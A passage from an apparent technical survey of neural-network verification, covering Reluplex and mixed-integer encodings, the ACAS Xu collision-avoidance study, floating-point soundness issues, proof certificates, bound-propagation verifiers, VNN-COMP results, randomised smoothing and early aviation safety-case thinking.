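Reluplex treats a unit's weighted sum and its output as two separate variables, and lets them disagree for a while. Suppose we ask whether f can return at least 0.5. In a simplified version of the search, x2 stays at 0, the second unit stays off, and the other values change as follows:

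| Step | x1 | First unit's sum | First unit's output | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y differs from h1 − h2 |
| Raise the unit's output | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Output differs from ReLU of the sum |
| Raise the unit's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Sum differs from x1 + x2 |
| Raise x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |

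The search finds the input (0.5, 0) without splitting a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case. Sometimes each repair breaks something else, so Reluplex splits a unit after repairing it five times.

Reluplex also keeps tightening the limits on every variable. If a unit's sum must be positive, the unit is on and needs no split. In the aircraft networks described below, splitting about 10% of the units often settled all the others. When the limits contradict each other, Reluplex identifies which earlier split caused the contradiction and can undo several splits at once.

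### The mixed-integer encoding

The main alternative adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, for each unit that could be on or off. If z is the unit's weighted sum, h its output, and l and u the lower and upper limits on z, the constraints are:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u × a
- h ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

When a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal z. When a = 0, the first and third force h to be 0. For the second unit of f, z lies between −1 and 1, so the last two constraints become h ≤ a and h ≤ z + 1 − a.

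A solver can start by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. For f, this is enough to show that the output is at most 1, because h is at least z and so x1 + x2 − h is at most x1 + x2 − z = 1. In harder problems, the solver has to try a = 0 and a = 1 separately, using branch and bound, which the next section explains.

The limits l and u strongly affect solving speed. Katz and colleagues tried a similar encoding in Gurobi, a commercial solver, with one very large constant in place of all the limits. Gurobi solved three of eight simple queries in about a second each and failed to solve the others in four hours. Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds.

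Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made verification much faster by using tight limits. Their verifier, MIPVerify, quickly estimates each unit's limits and refines them only if the unit might still switch. On one digit-recognition network, calculating limits for only the small region around each image, instead of for all possible images, reduced the average verification time from 58 seconds to 3.5.

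MIPVerify found the smallest adversarial changes 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. It could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, partly because few of them can switch on or off within a small region of inputs. For one digit classifier and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, it found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none.

### The ACAS Xu study

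Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the system tracks a nearby aircraft using a transponder and sensors such as radar and cameras. It regularly recommends one of five actions: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, or a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second).

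Engineers had stored the recommendations in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which was too large for older aircraft electronics. The 45 neural networks trained to replace it together needed less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous recommendation (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). It has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds), 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, and five outputs, one score for each possible action. The action with the lowest score becomes the recommendation.

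An earlier evaluation of the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out errors in situations that weren't simulated. Katz and colleagues therefore tried to prove ten properties. For example, to check that a network never recommends "clear of conflict" in a given situation, Reluplex searched for an input in that situation where that action had the lowest score. The times below are totals for all the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

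| Situation | Required behaviour | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear" score stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
| 2. Same as 1 | "Clear" is never the worst action | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear" | Proved for 42 | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Never "clear" | Proved for 42 | 3.5 |
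| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for 1 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear" | Proved for 1 | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously "weak left" | "Clear" or "weak left" | Refuted for 1 | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder near, previously "weak right" | "Strong left" | Proved for 1 | 27.7 |
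| 10. Intruder far away, previously "strong left" | "Clear" | Proved for 1 | 5.5 |

In total, Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples in about ten days of computing, and timed out five times. The number of nested splits always stayed well below 300, the number of units in each network.

Only some of the counterexamples revealed faults. The team decided that the 35 violations of the second property were acceptable, because the networks were strongly biased toward repeating their previous recommendation. The specification for that property was too strict. The counterexample to the eighth property was a real discrepancy with the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, and the team expected to correct it by retraining the network.

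Researchers still use these networks to compare verifiers. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes an improvement to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, that let it prove more properties on these networks and two other benchmarks.

### Collisions the proofs did not rule out

Each property concerns a single recommendation, whereas avoiding a collision takes a series of them. In the third situation, the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and flying towards each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. At the same altitude, they would meet in less than a second, too soon for a turn to help much. Whether they collide also depends on how the aircraft moves, how accurate its sensors are, how quickly a remote pilot responds, and what the intruder does, none of which the proofs covered. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft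 Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues that a safety guarantee has to include the system's movement over time.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) added a simple model of flight. They generously assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, started from every possible near collision, and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step they ran the networks to see which earlier situations could have led there.

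They usually found a path to a near collision within a minute, and the near collision also occurred when they replayed the path with the original networks and no rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the way of a faster intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into the intruder's path. Katz and colleagues' proofs are still valid, because none of the ten properties rules out a collision.

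Bak and Tran did prove safety when the aircraft itself flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies to a system that rounds its inputs to the grid before running the networks, so engineers would have to build that rounding into the aircraft. Random simulation was a poor substitute for their search because it rarely produced near collisions. A batch of 1.5 million encounters in which the aircraft stayed level with each other contained about 17 on average, and a batch in which they were converging vertically contained 0.07.

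### Rounding errors

Exact verifiers usually reason about real numbers, but computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which equals 0 instead of 1 in single precision, a common number format for networks. We can hide the same problem in f by adding 2^24 inside the first unit and subtracting it afterwards:

ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2^24) − 2^24 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

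With exact arithmetic, this network agrees with f on the input square, so a verifier can prove that its output never exceeds 1. In single precision, neighbouring numbers just above 2^24 are 2 apart. At (0.75, 0.75), the sum 1.5 + 2^24 rounds up to 2^24 + 2, and the network returns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the computer instead adds 2^24 to x1 before adding x2, both additions round down to 2^24 and the network returns −0.5.

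Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but trained networks have a milder version of the problem. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited it in three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove that no allowed change alters its label.
2. Find the allowed change that comes closest to altering the label.
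3. Make tiny random adjustments to the changed image until rounding errors alter the label.

They tested the attack on 32 images from each of two datasets, using five standard implementations of the network's calculations. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, each time producing an adversarial example that MIPVerify had supposedly proved impossible.

CROWN, a faster verifier that uses approximate bounds, did not make this mistake on the darkened images because its bounds were too loose to prove anything about them. Jia and Rinard therefore built a network to fool it. In exact arithmetic, one unit's weighted sum reaches 0 but never exceeds it, so the unit stays off. The label depends on whether the unit's output exceeds a constant of 0.0000001, so a small rounding error can turn the unit on and change the label. This would matter to a company that accepted an outsider's network because a verifier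 had approved it.

Jia and Rinard warn that a safety margin does not guarantee protection against rounding errors, because the network's designer can magnify them. An example of such a margin is proving robustness to changes of 0.1 but relying on it only up to 0.0999. A verifier can instead include a bound on the errors, but the bound may not hold on different hardware or software. Engineers can also restrict the network to coarse values, so that rounding can remove any accumulated error.

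Researchers can also verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding, but this is much harder. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), one configuration of the software verifier ESBMC solved 162 of 912 problems correctly and gave no wrong answers, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. Another verifier, CBMC, gave 371 correct answers but also reported 121 violations that did not exist.

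Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. The field's annual competition used to accept a counterexample that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so two verifiers could in principle give opposite answers and both be right. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a counterexample overturns another tool's proof only if it meets the specification with no tolerance when the organisers run the network in a fixed version of the software. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a correct one.

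### Proof certificates

Verifiers are complicated programs and can also contain bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) introduced a set of test problems for exposing false proofs and tried them on two leading verifiers with deliberately planted bugs. One bug made a verifier skip some of its cases at random. The problems exposed the planted bugs, but a verifier that passes them may still have others.

A certificate lets a separate, much simpler program check each answer. A counterexample is its own certificate, because anyone can check it by running the network on it. For a proof, the certificate contains the tree of cases and, for each final case, a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into an obvious contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

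For f, the first unit is always on, so the certificate needs two lists:

| Constraint | Multiplier, second unit off | Multiplier, second unit on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − y < 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y − x1 − x2 + h2 = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 + x2 − 1 ≤ 0 (off) | 1 | – |
| h2 = 0 (off) | −1 | – |
| x1 + x2 − 1 − h2 = 0 (on) | – | 1 |

In each column, multiplying the constraints by their multipliers and adding them cancels everything on the left and leaves 0 < 0, which is impossible. The checker also has to confirm that no inequality has a negative multiplier, that the two cases cover every possibility, and that the first unit is always on. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

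*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) writes the multipliers as exact fractions, so rounding errors in the solver can't make the checker accept a false proof. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check one list grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. But these certificates assume the network uses exact arithmetic, so the version of f with 2^24 in it has a valid certificate even though it returns 1.5 in single precision.

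The main practical difficulty is size. The tree of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units, and verifiers also record many unnecessary intermediate facts. For f, a verifier might record that h2 is at most 1, which neither list uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) traced each contradiction back to the facts it depended on and deleted the rest. Its best method made proofs 37–82% smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30–88%, while adding 7–20% to the verifier's running time.

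Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose first simplifying the network by merging units with similar limits. The certificate would have two parts, one proving the property for the smaller network and the other proving that the smaller network's range of possible outputs always includes the original's output. They expect shorter proofs but had not yet tested the method.

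Some researchers are instead trying to prove that the verifier itself is correct. Isac and colleagues consider this generally infeasible for a whole verifier, but it can be done for part of one. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, on the part of the VERAPAK verifier that divides the input region into smaller pieces. It proves that a model of this part always finishes and divides the region correctly. The proof does not cover the interchangeable routines that VERAPAK uses to check each piece.

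## Verification by bounding the outputs

Exact solvers can take hours to prove one property of a network with a few hundred units. A faster approach is to calculate a range that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce for the allowed inputs. If the whole range satisfies the specification, the property holds. If part of it does not, the property may still hold, because the calculated range is often wider than the true range.

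### Interval propagation

The simplest method carries a lower and an upper limit through the network, one layer at a time. For f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), with both inputs between 0 and 1, it gives:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 0 | 2 |
| First hidden unit | 0 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 − 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Second hidden unit | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

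The true range is 0 to 1. The last row has the first unit returning 2 and the second returning 0, which can't happen because both units depend on the same sum. When the first unit returns 2, the sum is 2 and the second unit returns 1.

Intervals are therefore too crude to prove that f never exceeds 1, but they can prove weaker properties. If we change each input by at most ε from (0.8, 0.8), interval propagation gives a lower bound of 1 − 4ε on the output for small ε. This proves that the high/low classifier keeps the label "high" (an output above 0.5) for any ε below 0.125, though the true limit is 0.55.

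### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how the units depend on the inputs. Suppose a unit's weighted sum z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, so that the unit could be on or off. Its output then lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin with any slope α from 0 to 1. Units that are always on or always off need no approximation.

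To find an upper bound for f, we start at the output and work backwards:

1. The output is the first unit minus the second.
2. The first unit is always on, so we replace it with x1 + x2.
3. The second unit is subtracted, so we replace it with its lower line, α(x1 + x2 − 1).
4. The output is therefore at most (1 − α)(x1 + x2) + α, which is largest when both inputs are 1. There it equals 2 − α.

A slope of 1 gives the exact upper bound of 1, because x1 + x2 cancels. A slope of 0 gives a looser bound of 2, the same as intervals give. For the lower bound, we use the upper line, (x1 + x2)/2, so the output is at least (x1 + x2)/2, which is never negative.

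A slope of 1 is not always best. The table compares f with a single unit and with the network g from the first section, ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 × ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5).

| Bound | Slope 0 | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound of f | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper bound of g | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Lower bound of ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

The verifier CROWN sets each slope by a fixed rule. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced its successor, α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop at any time and the bound will still hold.

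Earlier verifiers often used linear programs for this step. A linear program finds the best output bound for fixed limits l and u, but α-CROWN can tighten those limits too, by adjusting slopes, so its final bound is sometimes better. α-CROWN's calculations resemble running a network forwards and backwards, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very quickly.

### Branch and bound

Even the best slopes may leave a gap. Consider

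r(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5)

Its highest output is 0.5, but the best linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.75. To prove that r never exceeds 0.6, a verifier can use branch and bound, which Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) outline in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*:

1. Bound the output. Here the bound is 0.75, so there is no proof yet.
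2. Run the real network at an input where the bound breaks the limit. At (1, 1), r returns 0.5, so this was a false alarm.
3. Choose an undecided unit and consider separately the inputs that turn it on and those that turn it off.
4. Bound each case, and split again any case that remains unproved.

We split r into two cases, depending on whether its first unit is off or on. If the first unit is off, the output is at most 0, because the second unit can only lower it. If the first unit is on, using a slope of 1 for the second unit bounds the output above by (x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 + x2 − 1.5) = 0.5. Both bounds are below 0.6, which completes the proof.

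Sometimes the verifier must also use the condition that defines a case. If f's second unit is off, the output is x1 + x2, which has a maximum of 2 over the whole input square. But the unit is off only when x1 + x2 is at most 1, so 1 − x1 − x2 is never negative. Adding β times that quantity, for any β of 0 or more, keeps the upper bound valid, and β = 1 makes the bound exactly 1. The method β-CROWN adjusts these multipliers along with the slopes, and the verifier α,β-CROWN combines both methods with branch and bound.

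Without such a step, splitting may never finish. Suppose we split r on its second unit first. The "on" case is still unproved, so we split the first unit too. One of the new cases has the first unit off and the second on, which requires a sum that is both at most 1 and at least 1.5. No input satisfies this, yet simple bound propagation gives that case an upper bound of 1.5. Xu and colleagues noticed that earlier work had often overlooked this problem, and used a linear program to rule out empty cases when necessary. Their verifier was about 30 times faster than a basic one that used linear programs throughout.

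The order of splitting also affects the running time. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, give an example with two undecided units. The first has a weighted sum between −2 and 18, and the second between −4 and 4. At the input that caused the false alarm, the sums are 8 and 0, and the upper lines overshoot the true outputs by 1 and 2. Splitting the second unit therefore removes the larger error, whereas a rule that picks the widest range would split the first. In the team's tests, α,β-CROWN needed fewer cases and less time when it chose splits by this error than when it used established rules.

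Fukuda and colleagues used branch and bound to verify global robustness by comparing two copies of a network on similar inputs. They split on whether a unit's weighted sum is larger in one copy or the other, because they wanted to bound the difference between the copies. Their method solved more problems than splitting individual units did, but it is incomplete.

### Zonotopes and star sets

Other verifiers represent a set of possible values as a geometric shape. In a zonotope, each number is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. For f, the inputs are x1 = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5e₂. Both hidden units use the same e₁ and e₂, so the zonotope keeps much of the dependence between them. An undecided ReLU adds a new unknown for the approximation error. This gives f a range of 0 to 1.5, which is tighter than the range from intervals but not exact.

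A star set describes its unknowns with linear inequalities, so it can represent more shapes. An exact method splits the set in two wherever a unit could be on or off. For f, the second unit is off in one set and on in the other, and together the two sets give the exact range. The number of sets can double with each such unit, so verifiers often use an approximate star set first. If a property fails, the exact method can describe every counterexample, not just one.

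### Results of the verification competitions

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 benchmarks, or sets of problems, 16 of them in the main track. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem has a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark normally add up to at most six hours. Tools earn no extra points for speed. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100 and the others score proportionally, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080.

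Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and the organisers presented the results in Lisbon that July. The table shows the seven tools ranked in 2025 and one newcomer. Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers and missing counterexamples as incorrect.

| Tool | Main method | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Solved in 2026, of 3,373 | Incorrect in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
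| α,β-CROWN | Linear relaxation, branch and bound | 1 | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Several combined | – | 2 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 3 | 3 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | Logic solver with bounds | 2 | 4 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | Star sets | 5 | 5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 4 | 6 | 1,776 | 1 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 6 | 11 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | Sampling | 7 | 12 | 559 | 2 |

NeuralSAT lost third place in 2026 because of penalties. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed seven of the 24 main benchmarks, which may have helped its tool, but Vibecheck's score came within 3% of α,β-CROWN's. Two people at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

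A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, shows how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops. It solved 1,551 problems, about half as many as α,β-CROWN, though part of the difference may come from running without a GPU.

The competition also shows which networks remain difficult. These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks:

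| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Logical formulas written as networks | 100–35,000 | 100 | 100% |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Classifiers for small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

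Three tools solved all the ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, whereas Reluplex took about ten days on a similar set in 2017. Four tools solved every problem made from a logical formula. These problems are built in a way similar to those in the proof that verification is NP-complete, but their formulas have at most 100 variables.

Network size alone is a poor predictor of how hard verification is. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet all 18 of its problems were solved. Some of those problems allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves most units fixed. For the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks, the designers removed problems that CROWN could prove easily, so the percentages understate how often verification succeeds on ordinary images. The traffic-sign result overstates success, because all 36 solved problems had counterexamples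 and no tool proved any of the 45 properties.

Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This is weak evidence that its proofs were correct, because the designers had removed problems with easily found counterexamples, and no other tool found a counterexample to any that remained. A program that always answered "proved" would have received the same score. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation, which is not a proof. It solved all 60 problems in one benchmark and all 32 in another this way. The organisers hope to require proof certificates eventually.

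Networks can be trained to be easier to verify, but this usually makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained this way for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One classified 83.5% of the test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% would keep their correct label if each colour value changed by at most 2 out of 255. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly but had proofs for only 60.3%, partly because 14.3% of the attempts ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. A network trained for changes of up to 8 out of 255 classified 57.2% correctly and had proofs for 35.5% at that size of change.

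### Networks that control a physical system

VNN-COMP mostly checks single outputs. As with ACAS Xu, this is not enough to rule out a collision. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion competition for networks whose outputs affect their next inputs. The competition applied four tools to 12 benchmarks and compared the tools without ranking them.

A verifier starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, bounds the network's commands, bounds the resulting movement until the next command, and repeats. The errors in these bounds can grow at every step. Suppose a vehicle is p metres from its target and the controller moves it p/2 metres closer at each step. If p starts between 0 and 1, the true range halves each time. Interval propagation does not track how the movement depends on p, so it subtracts a range of 0 to 0.5 from a range of 0 to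 1 and gets −0.5 to 1. Its range grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step and is about 58 metres wide after ten steps, while the true range is about a millimetre wide.

The tools in the competition are therefore designed to keep track of how the command depends on the state. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models, which describe the movement as a polynomial plus a bound on the error.

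In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's acceleration. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and the verifier must prove that the cars stay a safe distance apart for five seconds. The network gives a command every 0.1 seconds, so the proof has to cover 50 commands. In another benchmark, aircraft avoid collisions by climbing or descending. The pilot may choose among several accelerations, and the verifier must allow for all of them. These networks are tiny, and Sasaki and colleagues say that verification methods still can't handle many of the very large networks in practical use.

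### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee for much larger classifiers because it only has to run the network. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that this label stays the same for every change to the input whose Euclidean length is less than

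R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B is the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With only two labels, the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

We can check the formula on the high/low classifier. At (0.8, 0.8) with σ = 0.5, about 94% of noisy copies get the label "high". Φ⁻¹(0.94) is about 1.56, so R is about 0.78. R exactly equals the distance from (0.8, 0.8) to the border between the labels because the border is straight. A curved border may be further away than R, but it can't be closer.

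Nobody knows p_A exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.25, this gives a radius of about 0.62. Using 100,000 copies raises the radius only to about 0.95.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so the deployed system has to classify many noisy copies of each input. Too much noise also makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter built a classifier for ImageNet photographs that was correct and provably robust, with high confidence, on 49% of test images for changes shorter than 0.5. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, such a change shifts each colour value by only a third of one brightness level out of 255. A change concentrated in a few pixels could alter each of them much more.

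### Proofs about transformers and language models

Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks of a similar size, partly because their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. If u and v each lie between 0 and 1, simple linear bounds place their product between u + v − 1 and u. When both are 0.5, the bounds are 0 and 0.5, while the true product is 0.25. Softmax needs further approximations. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify.

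One competition benchmark uses a language model without verifying it. Sentence-BERT, a transformer, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. In one version, the network recognises when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting lists. Two verifiers settled all 1,080 boxes, finding counterexamples in 662 and proving that the rest had none. A proof covers the rewordings inside the box, but another rewording could fall outside it. A counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces.

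Understanding a model can make a proof shorter. Testing f in steps of 0.01 takes 10,201 runs, but someone who knows that f depends only on the sum needs to check just 201 sums. Interval propagation gave a poor bound for f because it did not use this fact.

Jason Gross and colleagues tested the same idea on small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The models had one attention layer and learned to return the largest number in a short list. With 64 possible numbers in each of four positions, checking every list takes about 16.8 million runs. The researchers found that the models attended most to the largest number and then copied it. A proof based on this mechanism can cover many lists at once by bounding how much the smaller numbers could interfere.

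They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of it gave a higher guaranteed accuracy. The main obstacle was that each model also deviated from the mechanism in small ways with no apparent pattern. A short proof has to assume the worst about each deviation, and these worst cases add up even if the real errors mostly cancel. This could be a much larger problem in a language model with many layers.

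*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends a related approach to larger models. It uses gradients and zonotopes to estimate how far the outputs can move when the numbers representing a text change slightly. The tests included BERT-tiny, with 4.4 million parameters, and GPT-2, with 124 million. The method multiplies its estimated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 2, sampled inputs revealed no false guarantees in 450 tests. But at one size of change, the method could certify only 40% of cases, compared with 54% for a factor of 1.5. Because the evidence for the factor comes from samples, these results are weaker than a proof that covers every allowed change. The largest language models also have more than a thousand times as many parameters as this version of GPT-2.

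## How safety engineers and aviation regulators responded

Safety engineers had to decide what to do with neural networks long before anyone could verify one. In the 1990s and early 2000s, they usually kept networks in advisory roles, where the network made recommendations and a person or a conventional program made the decisions. In a chemical plant, for example, a network might flag signs of overheating in a reactor, but an operator would decide whether to shut it down.

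In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly describe this pattern in medicine, defence and industrial process control. They cite a 2001 review of many safety-related uses of networks, written for the UK's Health and Safety Executive. Networks often performed better than older methods, but nobody had produced a convincing argument that they were safe enough to act alone.

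### Why good test results were not enough

Engineers use a safety case to argue, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. They list the hazards, estimate how severe and how likely each one is, and write requirements to prevent them. They then have to show that the system meets those requirements. A British defence standard of the time, 00-55, called for arguments from both analysis and testing.

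Engineers can analyse ordinary software by reading the code and working out how it could cause a hazard. They could not analyse neural networks this way, so developers relied on the overall error on a set of test examples. Kurd and Kelly objected that this measures performance without identifying or controlling any particular hazard. Suppose a network that monitors a boiler is right in 99.9% of 10,000 tests. Its score would be the same whether the ten failures were all harmless false alarms or all missed cases of dangerously high pressure.

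Developers had tried combining several differently built networks or adding error bars to the outputs. Kurd and Kelly accepted that combining networks improved test results, but neither approach showed what function the networks computed.

Testing alone also takes too long when failures have to be extremely rare. Aviation authorities generally require that a catastrophic failure happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Retraining the network would change the function it computes, so the count would have to start again.

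Regulators license human pilots largely on the basis of tests, although nobody can read a pilot's reasoning from their brain. But examiners know a good deal about how people make mistakes. They can assume that a pilot who recognises a runway will still recognise it after a change to the view that is too small to notice, which they can't assume about a neural network.

### Kurd and Kelly's four criteria

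Kurd and Kelly proposed four criteria that a safety case for a network should meet:

1. **Correct mapping.** The network computes the intended function, or a part of it for which engineers have dealt with all the hazards.
2. **Predictable and repeatable behaviour.** Further learning must not spoil outputs that were already correct.
3. **Tolerance of faulty inputs.** If an input lies outside the specified set, the network detects and suppresses it, or stays in a safe state. Some applications may not need this.
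4. **No hazardous outputs.** The output stays within a specified set even if the input is faulty. A separate monitor or fixed limits could enforce this.

For the first criterion, they wanted evidence from the network's units and weights. Extracting rules only from its inputs and outputs would not be enough, because the network would remain a black box.

The small network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) shows why the third and fourth criteria are separate. If a broken sensor sends −3 for x1 while x2 is 1, both hidden units are off and f returns 0. That output meets the fourth criterion because it is within the permitted range, but anyone reading it would think both inputs were normal and low. To meet the third criterion, engineers could add a check that rejects any input below 0 or above 1.

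The first criterion is the hardest to meet. A network that always returns 0 is useless, yet it meets the second and fourth criteria and would meet the third with the same input check. The fourth can also be hard to meet when the danger depends on the situation. For example, a strong left turn is hazardous if another aircraft is on the left but may be essential if it is on the right. Kurd and Kelly therefore also counted departures from the intended function as hazardous, but this requires a specification of that function, which engineers often don't have.

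Kurd and Kelly also warned that the restrictions needed for a safety argument could remove the advantages of using a network. For example, if engineers stopped a network from learning after deployment, its behaviour would be easier to defend, but it could no longer adapt. The paper sets out what engineers would need to argue but does not work through the detailed arguments for a real system.

### A network with fixed weights on an F-15

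NASA wanted a network that could adapt because a damaged aircraft no longer responds to its controls in the usual way. In its F-15 Intelligent Flight Control System, NASA experimented with using networks to compensate for faults such as a stuck rudder or a missing control surface. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) describes one network that engineers trained in advance and another that learned in flight. It concentrates on the first because fixed weights made that network easier to check.

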